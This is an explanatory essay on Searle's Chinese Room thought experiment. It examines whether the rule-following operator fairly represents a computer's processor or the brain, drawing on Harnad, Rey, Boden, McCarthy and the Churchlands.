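# Whether the Person in the Chinese Room Is a Fair Stand-In for the Brain

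## The Chinese Room and the comparison of minds with programs

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) about whether a computer could understand a language simply because it runs the right program. A man who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters. People outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the answers, although the man understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that a computer following the same rules would not understand Chinese either.

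The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the paper with 27 comments from other researchers and Searle's replies, and the dispute has continued since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it as probably the most discussed philosophical argument in cognitive science since the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a computer should count as intelligent if it can pass for a human in a written conversation. Much of the dispute concerns Searle's decision to give the computer's job in the story to a person.

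### The claims made for Schank's programs

By the late 1970s some AI researchers had begun to claim that their programs understood English sentences by drawing on a store of background information. Searle used the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale as his example because it was the work of this kind he knew best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as SAM, the "Script Applier Mechanism" of Schank and his co-author Abelson.

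The program answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers were not in the stories. Searle gives two examples. In one, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the other, a man orders a hamburger, is very pleased with it, and gives the waitress a large tip before he pays his bill. Searle doesn't say in either story whether the man ate the hamburger, but any reader will say that the angry customer did not and that the happy one did, because readers know how restaurants work. Schank's machines held a representation of that sort of knowledge, called a "script", and used it to print the answers that a person would give.

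Searle did not deny that the machines could do this. He objected to two claims that he attributed to partisans of what he called strong AI: that the machine literally understands the story, and that the machine and its program explain how human beings understand stories. He added in a note that he did not mean to attribute these claims to Schank himself.

Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. Searle contrasted it with weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind that lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. He did not object to weak AI. The word "literally" separates strong AI's claim from the loose sense in which people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because it has a photoelectric cell. Searle thought such talk was natural, since our tools are extensions of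 our purposes, but he wrote that the issue would not be worth discussing if Schank's computers understood stories only in that sense. He was arguing against the stronger claim, which he found in a 1963 paper by the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people.

Searle said that the same arguments would apply to two other well-known programs, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU and Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, as well as to Schank's, and to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can compute whatever an ordinary one can. If he is right, nobody can escape the argument by writing a better program.

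### Three batches of symbols

Searle suggests testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked the way all minds work according to the theory. So he imagines carrying out Schank's program himself.

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and given a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch of Chinese writing, with rules for correlating it with the first. The rules are in English, his native language, and he understands them. Finally, he receives a third batch, with more English rules for matching its symbols with the ones he already has and for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back in response. All the rules pick out the symbols by their shapes, and Searle calls the symbols "formal" because a person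 can identify them this way without knowing anything else about them.

Unknown to the man, the people outside call the first batch of symbols a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers to the questions, and the rules in English the program. The room therefore copies each part of Schank's arrangement, from the background knowledge about restaurants to the question whether the customer ate his hamburger. The man does not know that any of it concerns restaurants.

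Searle then has the people outside give the man stories and questions in English as well, which he also answers. After a while he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers become so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. His English answers are too, because he is a native English speaker. But he knows what the English sentences mean, while he produces the Chinese answers "by manipulating uninterpreted formal symbols".

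The man can compare the Chinese stories with the English ones. He knows what it is to understand a story about a hamburger, and he can report that nothing of the kind happens when he works through the Chinese. Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees. He says he understands stories in English, less well in French, and less well still in German. But he does not understand Chinese stories at all, and he thinks the argument needs only clear cases like this.

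Searle then returns to the two claims about Schank's machine. He thinks the example disposes of the claim that it literally understands. The man has the right inputs, the right outputs and any program one likes, yet he does not understand a word, and the computer, Searle writes, "has nothing more than I have in the case where I understand nothing". He is more careful about the claim that the program explains human understanding. Because a program can run where there is no understanding, he claims to have established that running a program, whatever the program, is not enough for understanding. The program might still be part of what goes on when someone understands English. Searle allows this as an empirical possibility but has seen no evidence for it, and he says his example suggests, but does not demonstrate, that the program is irrelevant.

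In 1999 Searle published a shorter version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that leaves out the script and the English stories. The man has boxes of Chinese symbols, which serve as a data base, and a book of instructions, which serves as the program. Searle also states explicitly that if the man does not understand Chinese on the basis of running the program, then no other digital computer does so solely on that basis, because no computer, considered just as a computer, has anything that the man lacks. He says "other" because he is counting the man as a digital computer.

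### Programs, hardware and aboutness

Whether the man in Searle's Chinese Room can stand in for a computer depends partly on how the terms are defined. In this debate, a program is a set of instructions for transforming symbols according to their shapes. Hardware is the physical thing that carries out the instructions, including a processor, which executes them, and a memory, which stores the program and the symbols. Running a program, also called implementing or "instantiating" it, means going through its steps in a physical process. None of these definitions requires silicon or electricity, so a man who goes through the steps with pencil and paper seems to be running the program. Searle describes himself in the room as "simply an instantiation of the computer program".

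Besides understanding, Searle writes about intentionality, the philosopher's term for the property mental states have of being about something. It has no special connection with intending to do things. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Undirected anxiety lacks intentionality because it isn't about anything in particular. Someone who understands the story has thoughts about a hamburger, whereas the man in the room, working through the same story in Chinese, has thoughts about shapes and rules. Searle's main thesis, as he states it in the paper's abstract, is that running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality.

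Searle later extended the conclusion of his 1980 argument to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument does not directly support this extension, and that someone who rejects Searle's link between understanding and consciousness might hold that a program can produce understanding without consciousness. The 1980 argument uses the man's report that he does not understand Chinese.

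### Mind to brain as program to hardware

In his 1980 paper, Searle says strong AI assumes that "the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware". In Scientific American (1990), he presents the same comparison as a common summary of the view that thinking is merely the manipulation of formal symbols. Searle himself rejects the comparison because he thinks brains can cause things that programs cannot.

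People found the comparison of minds with programs attractive because one program can run on many machines, even if they differ in their materials and circuit layout. You learn why a chess program gave up its queen by reading the program, and knowing the chemistry of the chips doesn't help. If mental operations relate to the brain as a program's steps relate to the chips, a psychologist could describe what is essential about how people understand stories by writing down the steps as a program, without looking at a single neuron. Searle had supposed that this was the whole idea of strong AI. He remarked that nobody would bother with AI if it required finding out first how brains work.

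The comparison works only if what a program is sufficient for does not depend on the hardware running it, a condition usually called implementation-independence. Under this condition, if the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, it is enough in both a brain and an electronic computer.

Functionalism, a wider theory in the philosophy of mind, is based on a similar idea. It holds that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, not because of what it is made of, much as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop. Computational functionalists think the relevant roles are roles in processing information, so Searle's argument, if it works, counts especially against them.

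### A person in the brain's place

The comparison has four terms (mind, brain, program, hardware), and none of them is a person. This is a little odd, because we usually say that people understand Chinese. We would say that a woman in Beijing understands it, not that her brain does, although we suppose that she could not understand anything without her brain. So the comparison leaves open which thing would understand Chinese, if anything did.

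On the strong AI picture, the program for understanding Chinese runs on the Beijing woman's brain, just as a program for understanding stories ran on a computer in Schank's laboratory. In Searle's Chinese Room, the program runs on the operator, the man who follows the rules. He therefore has the same role as the brain, that of the hardware, or at least part of that role, since he also relies on a rule book and piles of paper.

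We can ask the operator whether he understands Chinese, and he will say no. We cannot ask a brain the same question, or at least no one ordinarily does. Searle's argument needs the operator's answer. He describes its form in his abstract as showing how "a human agent could instantiate the program and still not have the relevant intentionality".

The operator therefore has two roles. He is the mechanism that carries out the steps, and he is a person who already knew English and no Chinese when he entered the room. Searle does not keep these roles apart. Within a few paragraphs he writes that he behaves like a computer, that he is an instantiation of the program, and that "the computer is me". These descriptions may well be equivalent for his purposes. But a brain is only the mechanism, not a second person alongside the one whose brain it is. If the operator stands in for a brain, it is unclear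 whether his failure to understand Chinese should trouble a believer in strong AI. The believer may never have expected the hardware to understand, but has also said that any hardware will do, and a person following rules appears to qualify. Whether the difference between a brain and a person undermines the argument depends first on how much of the computer the operator is playing.

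## Which part of a computer the person in the room plays

In his 1980 paper, Searle describes the operator in at least four ways, and they don't all fit the same part of a machine. He calls the operator an instantiation of the program, the whole computer ("the computer is me"), "the robot's homunculus" and, by the end of his replies to his critics, "the only real locus of intentionality".

The man instantiates the program only while he is following its steps. But a computer, being a machine, is still a computer when it runs a different program. If the man is the computer, then the rule book and the paper are equipment he uses rather than parts of the computer.

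The homunculus comes from Searle's answer to critics who wanted to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle imagines himself in the room doing the job of the robot's computer. Without his knowing it, some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the limbs. In bad theories of perception, a homunculus is a little man inside the head who looks at what the eyes deliver. Searle remarks that, unlike the traditional homunculus, he doesn't know what is going on. In this story he is one component of a robot that also has a camera and limbs.

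Searle uses the phrase "locus of intentionality" when he considers what we would think of a very lifelike robot once we learned that a man inside it was shuffling symbols. He says we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy", and only the man would have thoughts about anything, in his case about which shape to put next to which. The phrase describes something the man brought with him rather than a part of a computer, and he would have it even if he were sitting in the room doing nothing.

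The researchers Searle was attacking were also inconsistent about whether the computer or the program understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the title of a paper Schank published in 1978 attributes understanding to his group's computer, but in the text he attributes it to the program, SAM.

### Turing's paper machine

The same question arises for a precursor of Searle's set-up, the "paper machine" that Turing described in a 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery". A paper machine is a person who carries out a program written in ordinary language, and Turing wrote that he had made one for playing chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that he is playing it. He follows the instructions and writes down a string such as "N-KB3", which a chess player reads as a knight's move. Someone outside the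 room who replies with her own moves might conclude that a good player is inside.

Turing knew about work of this kind from the war. He had written instructions in English for the people who helped to decipher German military messages, and they did not need to know what the instructions were for. Their job title was "computer", which then meant a person, and nobody would have counted a person's notebook as part of that person. "The computer is me" would have been an ordinary thing to say in 1940. The sentence is more confusing now, because an electronic computer's memory, which does the job of the notebook, is inside the case.

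The chess player could be the operator alone, or the operator together with his instructions and paper. For chess, we perhaps don't need to decide, since the moves are good or bad whoever deserves the credit for them. The question is harder to leave open for understanding, because understanding seems to need somebody who has it.

### Room, computer and brain side by side

In a 1990 article, Searle explained what each part of the room stands for. MIT's *John R. Searle, “Is the brain’s mind a computer program?”* (2015) reprints part of the article. The rule book and the baskets of symbols are again the program and the data base, the people who wrote the rules are the programmers, and "I am the 'computer'". Searle also mentions scratch paper and pencils for calculations in the 1980 paper. The table below compares these parts with those of an ordinary computer and a brain.

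| Job | Room | Computer | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the steps | The operator | The processor | No separate counterpart: neurons all over the brain do this |
| Holding the program | The rule book | Instructions stored in memory | No separate counterpart |
| Holding long-term information | Baskets of symbols | Data stored in memory | Connections between neurons, which also process signals |
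| Holding intermediate results | Scratch paper | Working memory | Passing activity and short-lived changes in the neurons |
| Taking things in | Symbols that people hand in | Keyboard, camera or other input device | Signals from the sense organs |
| Giving things out | Symbols that the operator hands back | Screen, printer or motor | Signals to the muscles |
| Writing the program | People outside the room | Programmers | No counterpart |
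| Understanding the instructions | The operator, who reads English | No counterpart | No counterpart |

The room matches a computer much more closely than it matches a brain. Almost every part of the room has a counterpart in the computer, except that nothing in the computer understands the instructions as the operator does.

### The operator as processor

In his 1986 paper *What's really going on in Searle's "Chinese room"*, the philosopher Georges Rey holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the person in the room is just the CPU (central processing unit) of a larger system. A CPU fetches an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next, and so does the person in the room. Under one of Searle's sample rules, he takes a "squiggle-squiggle" sign from one basket and puts it next to a "squiggle-squoggle" sign from another. He finds the rule in the book, moves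 the signs, and goes back to the book for the next rule.

A much smaller program makes it easier to see who does what. Suppose that Anna sits at a desk with a strip of paper divided into squares. The squares at the left end each contain a stroke, and the rest are blank. A paper clip marks the square she should look at. Beside the strip lies a card with P on one side and Q on the other. She also has these rules:

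| Card | If the square has a stroke | If the square is blank |
|---|---|---|
| P | Turn the card to Q and move the clip one square right | Draw a circle and stop |
| Q | Turn the card to P and move the clip one square right | Draw a triangle and stop |

Nobody has told Anna what this is for. The person who wrote the rules uses a circle to mean "even" and a triangle to mean "odd", and the card records whether the number of strokes so far is even (P) or odd (Q).

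Anna gets a strip with three strokes, with the clip on the first square and the card showing P. At each stroke she turns the card and moves the clip, so the card changes to Q, back to P, and then to Q again. The clip is now on a blank square and the card shows Q, so she draws a triangle and stops. The person who wrote the rules reads the triangle as "odd", which is correct.

The table of rules is the program. The strip, the card and the position of the clip are the memory. Anna is the processor.

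On a second run, Anna leaves after the second stroke and Ben takes over. The card shows P and the clip is on the third square. Ben never saw the first two strokes, and nobody tells him about them. He sees a stroke, turns the card to Q, moves the clip to the blank square and draws a triangle. The output is the same as before, and it would be the same if Ben were a mathematician who saw at once what the rules were for, as long as he followed them.

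The swap works because everything the next step depends on is on the desk. If Anna had thrown away the card and kept the letter in her head, she would have taken part of the memory with her, and Ben could not have continued. A real operator probably holds a little of the memory himself, if only by remembering which line of the book he is on.

So the operator's knowledge of what the symbols mean makes no difference to the output. Anna does have to read English and tell a stroke from a blank, but she doesn't need to know anything about odd and even numbers, just as Searle's operator doesn't need to know anything about hamburgers. If a native speaker of Chinese took his place and stuck to the rule book, the people outside would get the same answers.

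None of this shows that anything at the desk understands what an odd number is. Few people would say that Anna, the strip and the card together understand it. Strong AI doesn't imply that they do, because it is a claim only about the right program, and nobody thinks four rules are enough. Searle could cite the example as a case of correct answers without understanding. His critics could cite it too, because Anna's ignorance shows only that a processor can do its job without knowing what the job is. The example leaves open whether an operator's ignorance also shows something about the rest of the room.

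Nothing at the desk connects the triangle with odd numbers. It could also mean "on", if each stroke stands for one press of a lamp's switch and the lamp was off at first. Searle made the same point about the Chinese symbols in 1990, writing that a bored operator might decide they stand for chess moves, while someone looking in through the window might take them for stock market predictions.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989) that this fails for longer texts. If you decide that the character for "dog" means IBM, it has to mean IBM the next time it appears, and the reading soon stops making sense. McCarthy compares this with simple substitution ciphers in English, which generally have only one solution once they are longer than about 20 letters. He seems to be right about long conversations, though Searle's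 remark is safer for three strokes. But McCarthy is describing how an outsider could work out what the symbols mean, and the operator can follow the rules without attempting that.

Other critics describe the operator's job without saying which component he is. Ray Kurzweil and John Haugeland call him an implementer, and the philosopher David Chalmers calls him a "demon", meaning something that only helps the causal process along. Rey's answer, that he is the CPU, is more definite and fits the set-up well. The main mismatch, as the philosopher Margaret Boden points out, is that the operator is a conscious agent and a CPU is not. This is a difference in what does the job, but some critics think it is large enough to raise doubts about whether he is running the program at all.

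### The operator as the whole computer

If the operator is only the processor, "the computer is me" overstates his role. Searle's key lists the rule book and the baskets separately from the "computer", whereas an electronic computer keeps its program and data in its memory, which is part of the machine. Without the rules, the strip and the card, Anna is not a device for telling odd from even. She could count the strokes herself, but then she would be using a different method and would know what she was doing.

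In 1980 Searle was willing to call anything a "digital computer" if, at some level of description, we can correctly call it an instantiation of a program. He thought that brains qualify, and that everything else does too. By this standard the man is certainly a digital computer, but so is the man together with the book and the baskets. We therefore can't use the definition to determine which of them is running the program for Chinese.

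Searle's other defence is that no computer, considered simply as a computer, has anything that the man lacks. Whether this is true depends on what "has" means, since the man's rule book is on his desk while a computer's program is stored inside it. When critics press him, Searle removes this difference by having the man memorise everything, but the difference exists in the original room.

### The operator as the brain

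According to Searle, strong AI compares the brain to a computer's hardware. Hardware includes memory, so if anything in the room matches a brain, it should be the operator together with at least the baskets, the scratch paper and the physical book. Searle's robot story comes closer to this, because in it he and the contents of the room replace the robot's computer "brain".

Boden objects to that story for a different reason. She says that intentional states are properties of people, and that computational psychology "does not credit the brain with seeing bean-sprouts or understanding English". The brain is the causal basis of a person's intelligence, so it is a category mistake to describe the robot's substitute brain as understanding English. Searle could correctly answer that the man in the robot does understand English, since he is a person, but this is a way in which the man is unlike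 a brain.

Swapping operators shows this too. Ben could take over from Anna because she was carrying nothing that the next step needed. Suppose surgeons replaced a Beijing woman's brain, mid-conversation, with that of a man from Leeds who had never learned Chinese. Nobody would expect the conversation to continue, because her vocabulary, her memory of the question and her opinions about hamburgers all depended on the brain the surgeons took out. In the room, the counterparts of those things are on paper. The operator is at most like a brain with everything to do with Chinese moved to the shelves.

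Someone could replace the operator's rule book with a chess program, but nobody could remove the rules for Chinese from a woman's brain and leave the rest as it was, because a brain has no separate rule book. If her brain runs a program, the program lies in the way her neurons connect and respond. Those connections also store much of what she has learned, so her memory and processing are not divided as they are in an ordinary computer. Some regions, such as the hippocampus, matter especially for memory, but they also process signals.

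The brain doesn't read instructions either, whereas the operator understands an instruction in English and then follows it. A neuron fires when the signals reaching it push it past a threshold, and it would do so even if nobody had ever written down a rule describing this behavior.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland conclude from facts like these that the brain transforms vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than manipulating symbols by rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The firing rates of a group of neurons make up one such list, and the connections between neurons turn it into another. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think it uses the wrong kind of computation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held instead that there is considerable evidence that mental processes involve manipulating symbols. Even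 if Fodor is right, it doesn't follow that anything in the brain looks up rules as the person in the room does.

Believers in strong AI can't object that a man is made of the wrong parts, or that he works too slowly and one step at a time, because they have said that the hardware doesn't matter. Searle used this against the Churchlands in 1990. He pointed out that one unit can do in series any computation that many units can do in parallel, so one man with a rule book can carry out the same computation as a network. Believers in strong AI can still object that the operator is only part of the hardware, because that objection doesn't depend on what he is made of.

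Searle also rejects the comparison between brains and hardware, partly because the brain's operation produces mental states, whereas a computer does not produce its program in the same way. In the room, someone other than the operator wrote the rule book. Searle adopts the comparison only to refute the people who believe it, so he could say that a poor fit between operator and brain is their problem. That reply would be fair if the operator played the part they assign to the brain, but Searle has him play the processor.

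At the other extreme, some critics liken the operator to a single neuron, which contributes to understanding without having any. MIT's excerpts include this among the objections Searle lists. The comparison is good in that neither the operator nor a neuron understands, but the operator carries out every step of the program, and no neuron does anything comparable. Searle himself uses water pipes in the room to match the brain's synapses, and the operator turns the taps.

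### The brain inside the room

The room contains one real brain, the operator's. It lets him read English, recognise shapes and find the right basket. The room therefore has hardware at two levels. The brain supports the operator, and the operator, with his book and paper, runs the program for Chinese.

Computers often have layers of this kind. McCarthy, discussing the version in which the man has memorised the rules, compared the man to a computer running an interpreter, which he considered an everyday thing for a computer to do. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions. Python programs usually run this way. The chip runs the interpreter directly, but it runs the Python program only through the interpreter.

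Searle would reject part of this analogy. If the operator is like an interpreter program, then his ordinary English-speaking mind is a program running on his brain, which Searle denies. But we can separate the two levels without settling whether Searle is right, because we need only assume that the operator depends on his brain and that the running of the Chinese program depends on the operator.

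The comparison of minds with programs now applies twice. The operator's English-speaking mind runs on his brain, and a mind that understood Chinese, if the program produced one, would run on the operator and his papers together. Searle asks whether there is any understanding of Chinese, but the evidence he offers is a report from the English-speaking mind. When Ben replaced Anna at the desk, the brain and the mind there both changed, but the odd-or-even calculation continued.

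The room also relies completely on the operator, who does not rely on it, as the pseudonymous newsletter writer zinbiel points out in *Searle's Inside Man*. When the operator stops to consider whether he has understood anything, he is no longer following the rules for Chinese. If we ask him in English whether he understands Chinese, he answers as he would have before he entered the room, without consulting the rule book.

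## Why Searle put a person in the place of the hardware

Searle wanted an operator we could question. Near the end of his 1980 paper, he explains that he put a man, who "really does have intentionality", into the system to show that "the formal program carries no additional intentionality".

Putting a person in the room gives Searle a before-and-after test. The man enters with thoughts about many things, and he understands English but no Chinese. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it afterward, and Searle thinks he plainly doesn't. The test would have no agreed starting point with a computer, because the two sides disagree about whether a computer has any thoughts at all.

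Searle can use a man as the hardware because strong AI puts no limit on what hardware runs the program. The man also understands no Chinese, so the program could still give him an understanding he lacks. Otherwise the test might look rigged, since perhaps a program that would create a mind in a machine does nothing for someone who already has one.

### The argument step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the argument to two premises. If strong AI is true, then any system that runs a certain program thereby comes to understand Chinese; but Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The second premise packs several claims together, and it is easier to see what the person is for if we separate them:

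1. If strong AI is true, there could be a program that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could run that program.
3. If running it made the person understand Chinese, the person would know.
4. The person would know of no such understanding.

If all four are true, strong AI is false.

The opening premise only spells out what it means for a program to be enough. Searle grants for the sake of argument that the program exists, so he doesn't have to believe that anyone will ever write it. A believer in strong AI could add that people are the wrong kind of hardware. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, calls this special pleading. Anyone who says a computer is the right kind of implementation and Searle the wrong kind has conceded that the hardware matters after all.

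A person running the program by hand would be very slow. A processor that carries out a billion steps per second does as much in one second as a man working at one step per second does in about 32 years. Harnad replies that slowness is no obstacle in principle. Someone who thinks that computation becomes thought only when it is fast enough holds a different view, on which the program needs help from the hardware. Some critics also doubt that following rules in a book is the same as running a program, which is a more serious objection.

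Searle's argument needs a person only for the claim that the person would know whether he understood Chinese. Suppose we ask an ordinary computer, in Chinese, whether it understands Chinese, and it prints "yes". The program produced that answer, so only people who already believe that the program understands Chinese will count it as evidence. The man in the room can answer in English without consulting the rule book. This is an advantage because his testimony doesn't come from the program we are testing.

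His testimony could still be wrong. Harnad points out that we sometimes fail to recall a phone number and then find that our fingers can dial it. Perhaps the man understands Chinese in a similar way, without being aware of it. Harnad thinks such unconscious knowledge would have to be brief to count as understanding. Someone who exchanged letters with a pen pal for a lifetime and found them all inscrutable would be more like a sleepwalker than like a person who understands a language. That seems right about the ordinary meaning of "understand". But Harnad admits that the argument depends on treating understanding as a conscious state, and that Searle has no defence against someone who revises that notion, although he thinks Searle doesn't need one.

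Searle wrote in Scientific American in 1990 that his refutation is one "any person can try", using a language they don't know. Nobody has time to carry out the whole experiment, but we can follow a few rules, as Anna did with her strip of paper, and imagine following many more. Harnad accepts that this isn't proof, but says the only plausible prediction from what we know is that the man wouldn't understand Chinese. Many critics agree, including those who make the systems reply or the virtual mind reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

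### Harnad's way past the problem of other minds

Harnad edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* when it published Searle's paper, which did not impress him at first. He thought Searle was obviously right that a program sitting on a disk understands nothing, but that the systems reply was also right, because a running program might be part of a system that understands. As the umpire of the debate, he could not join it in his own journal, so in 1989 he published a critique elsewhere, "Minds, Machines and Searle". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing there that the argument "looks valid" on the face of it and works against the systems reply.

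Harnad meant to criticize Searle in an internet discussion group on AI, but he found the other objections to Searle so bad that he spent his time rebutting them. When he finally told Searle that they were opponents, Searle replied that they agreed on the essential point and asked why Harnad didn't say so. Harnad acknowledges the agreement in his 2001 paper. But the computer scientist Michael Dyer answered both men in *Intentionality and Computationalism* and concluded that the foundations of AI remained unchanged.

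Harnad thinks "strong AI" was an unfortunate name for Searle's target, since hardly anyone was willing to call their own view that. He calls it "computationalism" instead, a view many people do hold. Computationalists say that a mental state is just the state something is in when it runs the right program, and that the physical details of whatever runs the program don't affect that state. They also say that no empirical test for mental states is better than the Turing test. Harnad calls the independence from physical details the theory's "soft underbelly".

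Searle's reasoning starts from the problem of other minds. I know that I understand English, but I can't check directly whether anyone else does, because I would have to become that person. Instead, I go by how they behave and how much they resemble me.

Normally, only the thing itself can tell whether it understands, but computationalism, if true, provides one exception. If a computer understands Chinese purely because it is in a certain computational state, then anything else in that state must also understand Chinese, whatever it is made of. Searle can put himself in that state by running the computer's program, and then notice whether he understands Chinese. If he doesn't, neither does the computer. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope".

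The periscope works only if a mind depends on nothing but its program. If a creature's understanding also depended on its nerves or eyes, Searle could run the same program and still lack something that understanding requires. A computationalist can therefore avoid the test by saying that the physical details matter, or by giving up the claim that the computational state is a conscious mental state. Harnad thinks either reply abandons computationalism or the mind.

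For the same reason, Harnad draws a smaller conclusion than Searle. The argument fails against a system that is only partly computational, because Searle could not be the entire system. A robot's camera, for instance, turns light into signals. If Searle handles only the signals, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so his failure to see what is in front of the robot is little evidence of whether the robot sees it. Harnad also thinks that computation may well be part of understanding, and that the argument doesn't require anyone to study the brain rather than build other kinds of machine.

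His defence is good where it applies, but it may not apply to the room as Searle first described it. The periscope requires Searle to be in the same computational state as the computer. In the original room most of that state is on paper, just as the card and the strip on Anna's desk recorded how far her calculation had got. Harnad sees the difficulty and regrets that Searle left the rules and symbols outside the man, which invited the reply that the man is only part of the system. He relies instead on the version in which Searle memorises everything. The periscope therefore works only if a man who holds the whole calculation in his head can also see into it.

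### The class of systems that run the same program

In 2010, thirty years after the original paper, Searle restated his argument in more technical terms. He wrote, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the notion "same implemented program" defines "an equivalence class" of systems. An equivalence class is a collection of things that count as the same in some chosen respect, such as all the objects that weigh exactly one kilogram. Here, systems count as the same if they run the same program. The class for a Chinese program could include a laptop, a supercomputer and a man with a rule book, because membership doesn't depend on what a system is made of.

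If running the right program guarantees an understanding of Chinese, then every system that runs it understands Chinese. One system that doesn't is enough to refute the guarantee, even if many others do. Searle can therefore use a man as the computer without showing that he is a typical one, just as a single unusual swan can refute the claim that all swans are white.

Searle also argues in the 2010 passage that because the definition of the class ignores physical make-up, it necessarily leaves out the brain's specific biological powers to cause cognitive processes. That is true, but a description can omit what things are made of and still guarantee something about what they do. The definition of the one-kilogram class leaves out material too, yet every member of the class will outweigh a 900-gram bag of flour. Searle therefore needs an example to show that running the program doesn't guarantee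 understanding, and he uses himself. He says that "a system, me, for example" would not come to understand Chinese by going through the steps. A critic will ask whether the member of the class is Searle, or Searle together with his book and paper.

### Two complaints about fairness

People who call the operator an unfair stand-in may mean either that he misrepresents the strong AI conception of hardware or that he misrepresents the brain.

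Strong AI allows any hardware, so its supporters can hardly disqualify the man for having a mind of his own. A computer that runs a word processor alongside a Chinese program is still running the Chinese program, and so is the man if he thinks about something else while he works. Their better objection is that the man does only the processor's job.

The complaint about the brain is true, but Searle never claims that a brain is like a man with a rule book. He adopts strong AI's comparison only to work out what it implies.

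According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's argument rests on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shapes) doesn't suffice for semantics (what the symbols are about). The man in the room supports only the claim about syntax. Searle takes it as an empirical fact that brains cause minds, and he combines this with the result from the room to conclude that brains don't cause minds by running a program. None of this requires the man to resemble a brain. Searle can accept any difference a critic finds between brains and rule-followers and add it to his own case against comparing the two.

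Anyone who adopts a view in order to refute it has to adopt the version its proponents hold. Proponents of strong AI locate the mind in the program, but Searle looks for understanding in the person, who stands in for the hardware. They can therefore object that he is looking in the wrong place. This objection doesn't depend on any difference between a person and a brain, and it would apply equally if Searle had used a silicon chip that could talk.

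### Searle's reasons against the comparison

Searle also gives three reasons, separate from the thought experiment, why the mind does not relate to the brain as a program relates to hardware. They are worth testing separately because a reader who found them convincing could reject the analogy without needing the man in the room.

First, programs can run on absurd materials. Searle cites Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA and showed in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. In principle, the program for understanding Chinese stories could run on such a computer, or on a set of wind machines. Searle says that stones, toilet paper and wind are "the wrong kind of stuff" to have intentionality.

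A functionalist can answer that this is just a denial of functionalism. Stones seem unpromising, but so does brain tissue up close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapting an idea of Leibniz's, suggests imagining a brain so large that we could walk between the neurons. We would see squirts of chemicals and nothing that explained understanding. We believe that brains understand because we have brains and we understand, but we have no such inside knowledge of stones. Our intuition may also mislead us because most of us picture an ordinary toilet roll, while a full Chinese conversation would need an enormously long one.

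The monolingual English speaker in the same list is by far Searle's strongest example. Searle points out that he is made of the right kind of stuff, so if running the program teaches him no Chinese, the material can't be the reason. Searle can only assert that the stones understand nothing, and a determined functionalist can assert the opposite, but the man can at least say whether he understands.

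Searle's second reason concerns content. A program deals only with the shapes of symbols. Searle argues that a belief is the belief that it is raining because of its content, including the conditions under which it is true. The belief has no particular shape, since we can express it in indefinitely many ways, in English, French or Chinese.

This shows that a belief isn't the same thing as any one string of symbols, but few functionalists would say that it is. They identify the belief by its causal role. Looking at a wet window tends to produce it, and it tends to make people who want to stay dry take an umbrella. An English speaker and a French speaker can have states that play the same role but involve different symbols. Something with a shape can also have content, as printed sentences do.

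But if, as the functionalist answers, the belief is about rain partly because of its connections with rain, then a program that only takes in and hands out symbols lacks some of what the belief requires. Searle makes this point against the people who wanted to put the computer in a robot. By adding cameras and limbs, he says, they tacitly concede that understanding is more than handling symbols. So the reason from content has some force against strong AI, which claims that the program is enough for understanding, but much less against functionalists who accept that causes outside the machine help determine what a belief is about.

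The remaining reason is that the brain produces mental states, while a computer does not produce its program in the same way. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a lecture for BBC radio, Searle (1984) explains that the behaviour of the brain's elements causes mental processes, and that these processes take place in the structure made up of those elements. A computer doesn't write its own program; someone types it in, and it could have stayed on a disk for ever.

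Searle seems to be comparing the wrong things here. We should compare a mind with a running program, and the hardware does produce the running. Harnad corrects the comparison when he restates computationalism. He agrees that symbols on paper or a disk are not mental states, and he says that something has to execute the code before there is any candidate for one. When a chess program evaluates a queen sacrifice, electrical activity in the chip causes the evaluation, and the evaluation happens in the chip. This is at least similar to what Searle says about brains. The comparison is confusing partly because "program" can mean either the instructions or the process of carrying them out.

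### Causal powers

Searle would reply that running a program is still not enough to produce a mind. He holds that a formal program's only causal power is to bring about its next stage when something runs it. The particular machine will have other powers, such as a chip's power to give off heat. But these can't belong to the program, because the same program could run on something that lacked them.

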